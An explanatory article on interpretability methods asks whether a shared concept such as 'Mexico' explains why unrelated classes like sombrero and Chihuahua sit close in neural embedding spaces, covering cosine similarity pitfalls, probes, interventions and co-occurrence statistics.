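# Do Shared Concepts Explain Why Unrelated Classes Sit Close Together in Neural Embedding Spaces?

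## What does it mean to explain closeness in an embedding space by a concept?

To classify a photograph or choose the next word of a sentence, a neural network first turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This vector is the input's embedding, and the space is the embedding space. Angles and distances between embeddings often reflect how their inputs are related in meaning. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, traces this observation to 2013 work on word vectors, in which the angles between vectors matched relations of meaning between words well enough that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" led to "queen".

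Some neighbours are harder to explain because they are different kinds of things with no obvious resemblance. Concept-based analysis tries to explain their closeness by naming, in human words, an idea they share. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the general approach as proposing concepts that a network might use and then looking inside the network for what corresponds to them.

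Suppose that an image classifier, a network that assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list, places the classes "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" close together, although one is a hat and the other is a dog. Most people who see the pair will think of Mexico, and that shared association then seems to explain why the classes are close. This example is invented to illustrate the definitions and does not come from a real classifier.

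### Which vectors are close?

"Sombrero is close to Chihuahua" is ambiguous, because a classifier has at least three kinds of vector that could be compared. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, describes the last step of a standard classifier using two functions. The function f maps an input x to its embedding f(x), and g maps each label y to a vector of output weights g(y), called the label representation or unembedding. For each label, the classifier multiplies f(x) and g(y) entry by entry and adds up the products. The label with the largest sum gets the highest probability. The same description applies to language models such as GPT-2, where the labels are tokens (words and pieces of words).

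A photograph therefore has an embedding, and a class has a label representation, which the network multiplies by the embedding whenever it classifies a photograph. A class also has a centroid, which is the average embedding of all its photographs. Researchers compute the centroid separately, and the network never uses it.

Whichever vectors are meant, the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

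cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. One of Nielsen's examples includes the vectors a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 1). Their dot product is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Each vector has length √1.25, so the denominator is 1.25 and the cosine is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Whether 0.8 counts as close depends on the cosines of other pairs in the same space. Nielsen also proves that the cosine between label representations does not determine the probabilities that the model assigns.

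Closeness can depend on which of the three kinds of vector is compared. A photograph of a Chihuahua wearing a sombrero may well have an embedding near those of the hats, but it hardly moves the centroid of a class with a thousand dogs in it. In language models, "embedding" often means a token's input vector, the one with which it enters the network. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares these input vectors with the output vectors of the same tokens, in several models that store the two separately, and finds them largely at right angles. The similarities among input vectors also have a different spread from those among output vectors. A claim that two words are close therefore has to specify whether it is about input or output vectors, unless the model uses the same vectors for both.

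When an image classifier is trained for long enough, the choice between centroid and label representation can stop mattering, but the classes can also end up equally far apart, which leaves no closeness to explain. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image datasets with equally many pictures per class, and kept training long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on those pictures. Once the overall average was subtracted from the centroids, they converged on the same directions as the label representations. The centroids also spread out until every pair was separated by the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, the cosine would be about −0.001 for every pair, and "sombrero" would be exactly as far from "Chihuahua"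 as from "fire engine".

Real classifiers may not reach complete collapse, which takes prolonged training beyond zero error (*MahaVar*, 2026), although the trend towards it shows earlier. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the embedding space before that point by training small language models on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs contained a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the correct answer was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The labels contained no information that "red circle" has more to do with "red square" than with "blue star". After 30 passes through the data, the largest model nevertheless placed inputs closer together the more attributes they shared. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and the arrangement was approaching the equal spacing that Papyan and colleagues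 describe.

That is decent evidence that a shared attribute can pull distinct classes together without any instruction to do so. But it comes from a toy world whose builders chose the attributes, and nobody has a comparable list for photographs of hats and dogs. Zhao and colleagues also found that structure from shared attributes can remain visible in a network's earlier layers (stages of computation) when the layers near the output have mostly lost it. So a claim that classes are close should specify the layer, the stage of training and the kind of vector.

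### Two ways to share a country

Saying that two classes are close "because of a country" can mean two things. Both may be countries, like Laos and Peru, and psychologists call this relation between things of the same kind taxonomic. The relation is thematic when different kinds of things are associated with the same country, as a sombrero and a Chihuahua are with Mexico.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, illustrate the contrast with a dog, which is taxonomically similar to a wolf and thematically related to a bone. Likewise, coffee is similar to beer because both are drinks, and related to a mug because the two are used together. In the strict psychological usage, thematically related things play complementary roles in one event, like the cake and the candles at a birthday party in *Episodic Specificity in Acquiring Thematic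 Knowledge of Novel Words from Descriptive Episodes*. The hat and the dog that are each linked to Mexico share no such event, so calling the pair "thematic" stretches the term. The stretch is worth making because calling the pair "unrelated" would hide the link under investigation.

The two senses predict different patterns, and evidence for the first pattern is not evidence for the second. If a space groups countries as a kind, Laos should lie near Peru. If it groups things by the country they belong with, "Chihuahua" should lie nearer to "sombrero" than to "beret", and "French bulldog" should lie nearer to "beret".

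Cosine similarity alone cannot be used to distinguish taxonomic similarity from thematic relatedness. Xiao and colleagues took 659 word pairs that people had rated for both relations and compared the ratings with the cosines between word embeddings. For BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the rank correlation was 0.23 with taxonomic similarity and 0.24 with thematic relatedness. For a newer embedding model from OpenAI, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.18. These correlations are weak, and the cosines reflect a mix of both relations. By contrast, a score computed from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word categories, had a correlation of 0.62 with similarity and −0.37 with relatedness.

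Xiao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict both ratings from the OpenAI embeddings and some WordNet features. It reached 0.67 and 0.51, the second for relatedness. WordNet's own score correlated negatively with relatedness, so much of the 0.51 probably comes from the embeddings. If so, the embeddings contain much more information about thematic links than the angles between them show. These results all concern words, however. An image classifier trained on photographs and class numbers is never given the word "Mexico", so it could only learn a link to the country from what the pictures show.

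### What is a concept, and how does one read it from a vector?

In this literature, a concept is a property or idea that people can name. Schwalbe requires only that people can describe it in natural language and attach it to an input as a label, such as "striped", "wooden", "rainy" or "head". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a concept as a relation between a set of examples and a symbol such as "red". In the formal version, a concept pairs a set of objects M with a set of sentences T. Each set determines the other, because T contains the sentences that describe the objects in M, and M contains the objects that those sentences pick out.

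The formal version is useful because it shows where "Mexico" is ambiguous. The set of examples for "red" is fairly clear, but people could disagree about whether the set for "Mexico" includes a photograph of a Chihuahua on a sofa in Leeds. One person would include it because the breed comes from Mexico, while another would leave it out because nothing in the picture is Mexican. They would then be testing different concepts under the same name.

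The choice matters as soon as someone builds a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal vectors. Sharkey and colleagues set out the recipe. A researcher labels a collection of inputs as showing the concept or not, records the network's vector for each one, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. If the probe is linear, it amounts to a direction in the space: the further a vector reaches along that direction, the more strongly the probe reports the concept. Such a direction is a concept vector. (Other methods, among them sparse autoencoders, find directions first and leave the naming for afterwards.)

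If the examples used to train a probe for "Mexico" include sombreros and Chihuahuas, the probe will detect Mexico in both classes because it was trained to, and the finding is circular. A fair test would train the probe on other examples of Mexico, such as dishes, buildings and street scenes, and only then apply it to sombreros and Chihuahuas. Even so, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for.

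### Three claims in one sentence

"The concept Mexico explains why these classes are close" can assert any of the following, and people slide between them easily.

1. The concept can be read from both vectors.
2. The closeness depends on the concept: without it, the two vectors would lie further apart.
3. The model uses the concept to produce its output.

A successful probe supports only the first claim. The second needs its own evidence, as the earlier vectors a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 1) can show. Suppose a is the centroid of "sombrero" and b is the centroid of "Chihuahua", and that the first number records the tie to Mexico while the second records how often a person appears in the picture. Both first numbers are positive, so Mexico is readable from both vectors. Setting the first number to zero deletes Mexico and leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, 1), which point in exactly the same direction,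 so the cosine rises from 0.8 to 1. The centroids are therefore close even without Mexico, although a probe could read it from both.

Suppose instead that Mexico lies along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1). Both vectors also have large components in this direction, so a probe would again succeed. Removing those components leaves (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions. The cosine falls to −1, so the closeness did depend on the concept. In two dimensions, whatever remains lies on one line, so the cosine can only be 1 or −1. In a real embedding space it would be somewhere in between, and the size of the drop would be the interesting quantity.

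The third claim is about what the network does, so testing it requires an intervention, which means changing an input or an internal vector on purpose and measuring what the model then does. For example, one could weaken the Mexico component in the embedding of a hat photograph and see whether the probability of "sombrero" changes. Changing the centroid would not test the claim, because the network does not use the centroid in its computation. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a probe cannot replace an intervention, because one can train a successful probe on internal vectors that have no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions can then test.

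Each claim commits someone to more than the one before, but does not necessarily include it. A model might use Mexico to tell sombreros from other hats, while sombreros sit close to Chihuahuas for another reason, such as the people in the pictures. Anyone who says that Mexico explains the closeness and is also part of how the model works needs evidence for both the second and third claims.

The difference between the first claim and the third is one of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produces the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking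 explanations would coincide with correct answers, but the highlighting would not reflect how the model decides.

The explanation "both belong with Mexico" is plausible before anyone has examined the network, because it fits what people know about hats and dogs. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore keep human judgement out of any test of faithfulness, since people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility. They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. Mexico could matter a good deal when the classifier processes an image of a hat at a street festival and hardly at all when the image shows a dog on a sofa.

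## Does closeness between labels predict what the model does?

Suppose the label representations of "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" have a cosine of 0.8, and someone wants to explain this by the labels' shared association with Mexico. Nielsen proves that, for the standard kind of classifier, one can change this cosine to 1 or −1 without changing any of the classifier's probabilities. One therefore can't infer from the 0.8 that photographs with a high probability for one label tend to have a fairly high probability for the other.

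### Moving every label vector at once

The classifier computes a score f(x) · g(y) for each label y and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all labels y′. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. We now add the same arbitrary vector c to every label representation.

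1. The score of label y becomes f(x) · (g(y) + c) = f(x) · g(y) + f(x) · c. The extra term depends on the photograph but is the same for every label.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the numerator becomes exp(f(x) · g(y)) × exp(f(x) · c).
3. Every term in the denominator gains the same factor, exp(f(x) · c), which therefore comes out of the sum.
4. The factor cancels, and the original probability is left.

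The cosines do change, because adding c moves the tips of the arrows relative to the origin. Nielsen's example starts from the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1):

| Added to every label vector | First label | Second label | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

We can do the same with any two different label vectors by drawing a line through their tips and shifting all the label vectors together until the origin is on that line. The cosine is then −1 if the origin is between the two tips, and 1 if it is beyond one of them. Because every label shifts by the same amount, we cannot choose each pair's cosine independently. But for any single pair, there is an equivalent model in which the two labels point in opposite directions. A shared concept such as "both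 belong with Mexico" would be a strange explanation for closeness that can disappear while the classifier's behaviour stays the same.

The theorem covers label representations in softmax classifiers, including ordinary image classifiers and language models that predict the next token. It does not cover input embeddings, because adding c to every photograph's embedding changes the score of label y by c · g(y). This amount differs from label to label, so the probabilities normally change too. A classifier that also adds a separate constant to each label's score could cancel the difference. Class centroids are averages of input embeddings, so the theorem does not cover them either.

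### Why centring is not enough

One fix is to centre the label vectors by subtracting their average from each. Two models that differ only by a shift then have the same centred vectors, so the cosine between any two labels has one definite value. Training may already push the vectors towards being centred, because weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours smaller vectors. The centred version has the smallest sum of squared lengths of all the shifted versions.

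A definite value need not be an informative one, however. Nielsen points out that labels with a low cosine can still have high probability for the same inputs after centring, and that giving all the vectors a fixed length does not restore the guarantee either. An invented classifier with four labels shows both problems:

- sombrero (1, 3)
- Chihuahua (1, −3)
- fedora (−1, 3)
- poodle (−1, −3)

These vectors average to zero and all have length √10. "Sombrero" has a cosine of 0.8 with "fedora" and −0.8 with "Chihuahua". The first coordinate could be read as the tie to Mexico and the second as the contrast between hats and dogs. A photograph of a Chihuahua wearing a sombrero might have the embedding (5, 0), which is strongly tied to Mexico and neutral between hat and dog. "Sombrero" and "Chihuahua" then each score 5, and the other two labels each score −5. "Sombrero" and "Chihuahua" each get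 a probability of almost 50%, although their vectors point in nearly opposite directions, while "fedora", the close neighbour of "sombrero", gets about 0.002%.

For a photograph with the embedding (0, 5), "sombrero" and "fedora" would share the probability instead. So which labels share the probability depends on where the embeddings of actual photographs lie, and the cosine between two labels contains no information about that.

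The softmax formula also shows what does matter. Dividing the probability of label a by that of label b and taking the logarithm gives

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

so the comparison depends on the difference between the label vectors and on the input. If the difference is tiny and embeddings are not very long, the two labels must get similar probabilities. Extreme closeness between vectors of equal length therefore does constrain the model, but 0.8 is nowhere near extreme. In the example, the difference between "sombrero" and "fedora" has length 2 and the embedding has length 5, which is enough to make one label about 22,000 times as probable as the other.

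Conversely, two models can have identical cosines and make different predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) contains an example with five labels in a plane. The second model has the first model's label vectors rotated 45 degrees clockwise and its embeddings rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise. The angles between labels and the angles between embeddings stay the same, but the second model assigns label 2 to inputs that the first assigns label 1, and label 3 to inputs that the first assigns label 2.

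### What can be inferred from cosines

*What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, shows that the answer depends on the type of classifier. Some classifiers can give a photograph several labels at once. They pass each score separately through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so a label's probability exceeds one half when its score is positive. The labels share no denominator, so the cancellation above does not happen, and shifting all the label vectors would change the probabilities.

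For a sigmoid classifier, Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. They call this set the sign pattern, since it depends only on which scores are positive. The vectors' lengths don't matter because making a label vector longer cannot change the sign of its score. For example, if three label vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the middle vector points the same way as the sum of two suitably scaled outer ones. Its score is therefore positive whenever both of theirs are, so no input can have the two outer labels without the middle one.

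A single cosine is much less informative than the full set. As long as two label vectors do not lie on one line, each of the four combinations (both labels, only the first, only the second, or neither) has some embedding that produces it. A cosine of 0.8 between "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" therefore rules out none of these combinations, even in a sigmoid classifier. The result also covers only which combinations are possible, not how often they occur.

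A softmax classifier ranks label a as more probable than label b when f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) is positive. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all differences of label vectors therefore determine which rankings are possible. These rankings cannot be worked out from the cosines between the label vectors themselves. Their poster shows two models with the same cosines between labels, but in one of them a certain class can never rank first.

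This can happen with three label vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another and a fourth halfway between two of them. If the fourth also has length 1, it gets the highest score whenever an embedding points in its direction. If its length is only 0.4, its tip lies inside the triangle formed by the other three tips. Its score is then a weighted average of their scores and can never be the highest, even though its cosines with the other vectors are unchanged. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez) describes classes that can never be predicted as a known risk in classifiers whose output layer has too few dimensions for its classes.

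To test for a shared concept of Mexico, it may be better to compare "sombrero minus fedora" with "Chihuahua minus poodle" than to compare "sombrero" with "Chihuahua". In the four-label classifier, both differences are (2, 0), so they are exactly parallel, and no shift can alter that. Moving an embedding in that direction raises the score of the sombrero relative to the fedora and of the Chihuahua relative to the poodle. This doesn't show whether the network moves embeddings in that direction when a picture contains something Mexican, which would take an intervention to test.

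### Stretching the space

Shifts are harmless only on the label side. Rescaling affects embeddings as well, and the best-known result about it comes from recommender systems. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If the first number in every item vector is multiplied by 10 and the first number in every user vector is divided by 10, all the dot products stay the same, and so do the predictions. But two items with the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) would then have (10, 0.5) and (5, 1), and their cosine similarity would rise from 0.8 to 0.99.

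Their proof covers linear matrix factorisation. The data form a table X of users and items, and training finds matrices A and B such that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of B are the item vectors, and the rows of XA are the user vectors. The penalty against overfitting determines whether one can rescale the coordinates freely. If the penalty applies to the product ABᵀ, replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the training objective unchanged for any invertible diagonal matrix D (a matrix that rescales each coordinate separately). In the extreme case of as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items zero, while another gives quite different cosines for the same predictions.

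If the penalty applies to XA and B separately, the embeddings can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily, and the solution is unique apart from rotations. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines measure meaning well. They also cite experiments in which the first penalty gave better predictions on new data, so it can't simply be dismissed as a bad choice. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, they compared three permitted rescalings of one trained model and found very different similarities between items. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

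Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applies the argument to any hidden vector h that a network passes to a linear layer with weights W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, leaves the layer's output Wh unchanged because D⁻¹ undoes D. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that rotating all vectors and scaling them by a common factor preserves every cosine, since the factor cancels. But if D stretches the vectors unevenly, the angles between them generally change.

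To measure the effect of such maps, Cain inserted them into two small trained networks and compensated for them in the final layer, so predictions stayed the same. Cosines between hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Cain also compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. It was about 0.72 in both networks. Cain reads the digits result as a change in 28% of the neighbours, but the index divides by the size of the combined list, not by ten, so 0.72 means that roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed.

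Cain chose these maps, and training may never produce anything like them. The experiments show that predictions do not fix the angles, but they don't show how much the angles vary between networks that people actually train. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) have some evidence on this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They restate a known limit on how much the vectors of two softmax models can differ when the models give exactly equal probabilities. If the vectors vary in every dimension of the space, the two models' embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, and so do their label vectors after one label's vector is subtracted from all of them.

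When the probabilities are only almost equal, this limit no longer applies. Nielsen and colleagues constructed two models with nearly the same outputs in which labels that are neighbours in one are far apart in the other. They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that some performed about equally well but had substantially different representations. The problem therefore arises in ordinary training, and a surprising pair of neighbours in one network may not be neighbours in another. It may be less severe in larger models, since wider networks had more similar representations in the paper's experiments on synthetic data.

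There is also evidence that an angle can be a good guide to a model's output, but it concerns the angle between an image and a label rather than between two labels. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) reports that a trained image classifier's label vectors can serve as prototypes, with each image given the label whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's embedding. The paper derives this from neural collapse, because once a network has reached it, the highest cosine and the highest score pick out the same label. Collapse also makes the angles between labels all equal, so in such a network those angles don't help predict the output.

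### Does normalising the vectors solve the problem?

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the algebra of Steck and colleagues but attributes the problem to training a model with dot products and then comparing its vectors by angle, rather than to cosine similarity itself. If all vectors have length 1 throughout training, the dot product equals the cosine, and rescaling a coordinate would normally break the length constraint. Distances and angles then also give the same ranking of neighbours, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Steck and colleagues had already suggested training for cosine similarity as a remedy.

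The timing of normalisation matters because dividing each vector by its length after dot-product training doesn't change the cosine similarities. The cosine formula already includes that division, and by then an arbitrary rescaling may have changed the vectors' directions.

The claim that normalisation removes the freedom completely is slightly too strong. Suppose the four item vectors are (±0.707, ±0.707). Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.225 and their second by 0.707 gives (±0.866, ±0.5). The vectors still have length 1, but the cosine between the two with positive first coordinates rises from 0 to 0.5. If the user vectors are (±0.866, ±0.5), dividing their coordinates by the same factors gives (±0.707, ±0.707), so they also keep length 1 and all the predictions stay the same. This requires a very symmetrical arrangement, and Bouhsine's argument holds for vectors in general positions.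 PulseAugur, a news aggregator, reports that the author has withdrawn the paper, but gives no reason.

Where normalisation works, it answers the objection about rescaling by giving the cosine a definite value, but it doesn't make that value a guide to the probabilities. In the hat-and-dog example, all four label vectors could be scaled to length 1, with longer embeddings to compensate, and "sombrero" would still share its probability with the label that points in almost the opposite direction.

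### How close is 0.8?

The same cosine also means different things in different models. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into an embedding. The comparison used 1,379 pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings, which Tacheny rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder, which suggests nearly the same meaning, and 0.189 for another, which suggests little in common. People rated 24.5% of all pairs at 0.8 or higher, but the share with a cosine of at least 0.8 was 17.5% for one encoder and 84.5% for another.

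The encoders were much better at ranking the pairs, and their rank correlations with the human ratings were all between 0.81 and 0.86. Tacheny therefore fitted a function for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale without reversing the order of any two pairs. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between converted scores and human ratings was at most 0.039, compared with up to 0.359 before conversion. The converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets rated under different instructions, so the scale depends on the ratings used to fit it. It also measures similarity between sentences and shouldn't be expected to measure whether a hat and a dog share a country.

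Much of the difference between encoders comes from anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a narrow cone. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the cosines of unrelated sentences would be close to 0, typically within about 0.04 in a space of 768 dimensions. In a cone, all the vectors share a large component, which raises every cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding a third coordinate of 2 to each gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. Earlier studies that Tacheny cites found such cones in BERT and GPT-2, where even unrelated items had high cosines.

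A cone can also produce hubs, vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. In this example, the vector (0, 0, 2) points along the middle of the cone. Its cosine with each of the other two vectors is 0.89, so it is the nearest neighbour of both, although it lacks what distinguishes them. If "Chihuahua" were such a hub, it would be close to "sombrero", and probably to "fire engine" and "teapot" as well. Before attributing the closeness of "Chihuahua" and "sombrero" to a shared association with Mexico, we would want to know how many other classes have "Chihuahua" among their neighbours, and whether "sombrero" is closer to it than other hats are. Even if a pair stands out in these comparisons, something else could explain its closeness, such as co-occurrence in the training data or superposition.

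## What else can bring unrelated classes close together?

The Chihuahua and sombrero classes could sit close together even if the network has learned nothing about Mexico. The training photographs might show Chihuahuas wearing sombreros, or show both against the same background, such as a yellow wall. The network might also have too few dimensions to store the two classes separately. Each explanation has different implications that we can check in the network or its training data.

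### Things that occur together

A raw count of shared photographs is a poor measure of association, because common things occur together with almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two labels occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))]

Suppose we have 10,000 photographs, each of which can have several labels. There are sombreros in 100 of them, Chihuahuas in 200, teapots in 200 and people in 5,000. If sombreros and Chihuahuas were independent, we would expect 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 photographs with both. The counts in this table are invented:

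| Pair | Photographs with both | Expected by chance | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sombrero, Chihuahua | 40 | 2 | 3.0 |
| sombrero, person | 80 | 50 | 0.5 |
| sombrero, teapot | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Sombreros appear with people twice as often as with Chihuahuas, but half of all the photographs contain people, so the PMI is much lower.

Chollet (2016), in *Information-theoretical label embeddings for large-scale image classification*, built label vectors from such numbers alone. The method computes the PMI of every pair among about 17,000 labels, using 2.8 million hand-annotated images. It then factorises the table so that the dot product of two labels' vectors approximates their PMI. The nearest neighbours of "flower" included "petal" (cosine 0.39) and "floristry" (0.25), and those of "tree" included "branch" (0.23) and "natural environment" (0.22). Other neighbours were near-synonyms,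 such as "horse" and "horses" (0.69).

The computation used only the annotations, so co-occurrence alone is enough to make labels close. The labels in these examples are also fairly similar in meaning, but Chollet points out that they don't have to be. Clothes and people are very different things, but they almost always appear together in social media images.

Chollet then trained an image network to output these vectors, so the closeness was in the training targets from the start. Such targets can also come from text. In *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023) made targets for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The usual target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. They mixed it with the similarities between the class names' word vectors, which come from statistics about which words occur together. In a two-dimensional map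 of the mixed targets, "sea" lies among "crab", "dolphin" and "shark". A classifier trained on such targets could learn from text that sombreros go with Chihuahuas, whatever its photographs show. Anyone explaining closeness should therefore find out how the network's builders made the targets.

Most image classifiers are trained with one correct class per photograph, so objects from two classes can appear together even though their labels never do. If many photographs labelled "sombrero" also contain a Chihuahua, the dog's ears and muzzle become evidence for "sombrero", and the two classes' embeddings can acquire a common component. In that case, retraining without the photographs that contain both should move the embeddings further apart.

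### Is co-occurrence a rival to the country at all?

The counts for sombreros and Chihuahuas have two possible explanations. In the first, 500 of the 10,000 photographs show Mexican settings, and those 500 contain all the sombreros and Chihuahuas. We would expect 100 × 200 / 500 = 40 of them to contain both by chance, which is the number in the table. The Mexican settings would then account for all of the PMI, with no further connection between sombreros and Chihuahuas.

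The other possible explanation is that the 40 photographs come from pet owners around the world who put costume hats on small dogs. The two classes would then also occur together more often than chance in photographs without Mexican settings, and Mexico would explain little. We can distinguish the two explanations by calculating the PMI separately for photographs with and without Mexican settings.

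If Mexico is the common cause, the classes might stay close even after we remove the 40 joint photographs, because both would still appear with other Mexican things. Experiments with words support this possibility. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) trained word vectors on a large collection of web text and tested them with analogies such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to what?" They then deleted every sentence that contained both a capital and its country, and trained new vectors. Accuracy on well-known capitals fell only from 61.7% to 53.0%. When they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from the list of capitals and countries, accuracy was 51.4%.

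The loss was larger for a longer list of world capitals, from 49.4% to 31.3%, so direct co-occurrence contributes. But the vectors can evidently contain the connection between "Paris" and "France" even when the two words never share a sentence. Analogies test whether pairs of words are arranged in a regular way, which is related to closeness but isn't the same thing.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. Standard word embedding methods in effect learn the strongest patterns in a table of values close to PMI. In these embeddings, the names of the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues took such a table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia, removed the co-occurrences between months, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in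 the right order, though the researchers left May out of this analysis.

Other words still carried information about the order of the months. "Ski" is associated more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August. Pairs of months fill only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, while season affects many words, so removing those entries hardly changes the strongest patterns. A few highly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

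In Karkada and colleagues' mathematical model, each word is most common at a certain time of year, and any two words occur independently of each other once the season is known. Over the whole year, words that peak at nearby times therefore co-occur more often than they would by chance. The season is a shared concept that acts through co-occurrence, as Mexico does in the first story about the photographs. Karkada and colleagues suggest that a similar argument applies to geography.

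If "sombrero" and "Chihuahua" stay close after the model is retrained without photographs that contain both, the reason may be that both appear with the same cactuses, market stalls and street musicians. This is nearly what people mean by a shared concept. But to call that concept "Mexico", we would need to show that the effect depends on things being Mexican rather than festive or sunny.

### Things that look alike

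A shared texture, scene or watermark can also bring two classes together, even if their objects never appear in the same photograph. The effect is the same as in the cone of embeddings, where adding a third coordinate of 2 to (1, 0) and (0, 1) raised their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Suppose the first two coordinates record hats and dogs, and the third is 2 if there is a yellow wall in the background and 0 if there isn't. If every photograph of a sombrero or a Chihuahua has the wall, the cosine between the class centroids is again 0.8. If only half the photographs in each class have it, the centroids are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the cosine is 0.5.

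A photo agency's watermark can raise the cosine in the same way. We can test for either by recomputing the centroids from photographs without the wall or watermark, or by editing it out. If the shared feature was responsible, the cosine should drop, even though the hat and the dog are both still associated with Mexico.

Yellow walls may be typical of the Mexican towns in the photographs, and so part of what the network has learned about Mexico. If so, other signs of Mexico should affect the embeddings in a similar way. If only yellow walls affect them, "yellow wall" is a better explanation than "Mexico".

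Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, look for shared visual properties without a prepared list of concepts. Their method starts from one image and uses the network's neurons, the units whose outputs make up its internal vectors:

1. Record which neurons are active for the image, meaning that their output is above zero.
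2. Form a group of five to ten images, including the original, whose patterns of active and inactive neurons are most alike.
3. Choose roughly 9 to 15 neurons whose states best distinguish this group from the other images.
4. Collect all images for which these neurons are in the same states. Chang and colleagues call the result a relaxed decision region.

One region contained images from the classes "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker". Chang and colleagues looked at the images and described the shared concept as a person with a stick. Someone who saw only the class names might guess a different concept, such as a night out.

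They also used the method to investigate errors. For each misclassified image, they chose neurons that distinguish its group from images of its true class, and highlighted the parts of the picture that activate them. When a network mistook a French bulldog for a Saluki, a tall, slender breed, the highlighted feature was long legs. Another network mistook a reel for a carousel, and a human annotator had separately noted that the picture showed a child holding the reel. Neither explanation involves where the dog or object comes from.

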